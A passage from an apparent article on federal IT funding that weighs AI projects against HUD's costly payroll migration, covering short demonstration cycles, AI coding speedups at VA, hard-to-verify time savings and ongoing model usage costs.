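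AI projects may do better in some ways. An agency can often add an AI tool to a system it already has, avoiding a long, expensive migration like the one that hurt HUD, and see results within months. According to GovCIO Media & Research, the Board now looks for short development cycles, monthly reports and quarterly demonstrations with real users. If a help-desk agent saves no time, that should be obvious by the second or third demonstration, whereas HUD took years to conclude that its migration would not pay off.

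AI may also make the older kind of project cheaper. Posilkin described a VA team that digitized forms faster after switching to AI coding tools partway through the project. If AI also speeds up a payroll migration, HUD's transition costs would be too high an estimate for it.

In other ways, AI forecasts are harder to trust than the older ones. An agency can check its bills to see whether it has stopped paying for a mainframe, but it can't check the hours AI has saved that way. The fund reports that machine learning cut the staff effort needed to publish public land records by 80 percent, but it does not say how many hours that was.

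Agencies could also easily repeat the mistake HUD and VA made. Both did not anticipate costs that continued after the new system was in place, and AI usage charges are another such cost. An agency that forecasts the hours its staff will save but not the price of the models could find, as HUD did, that its new system works yet costs as much as it saves.
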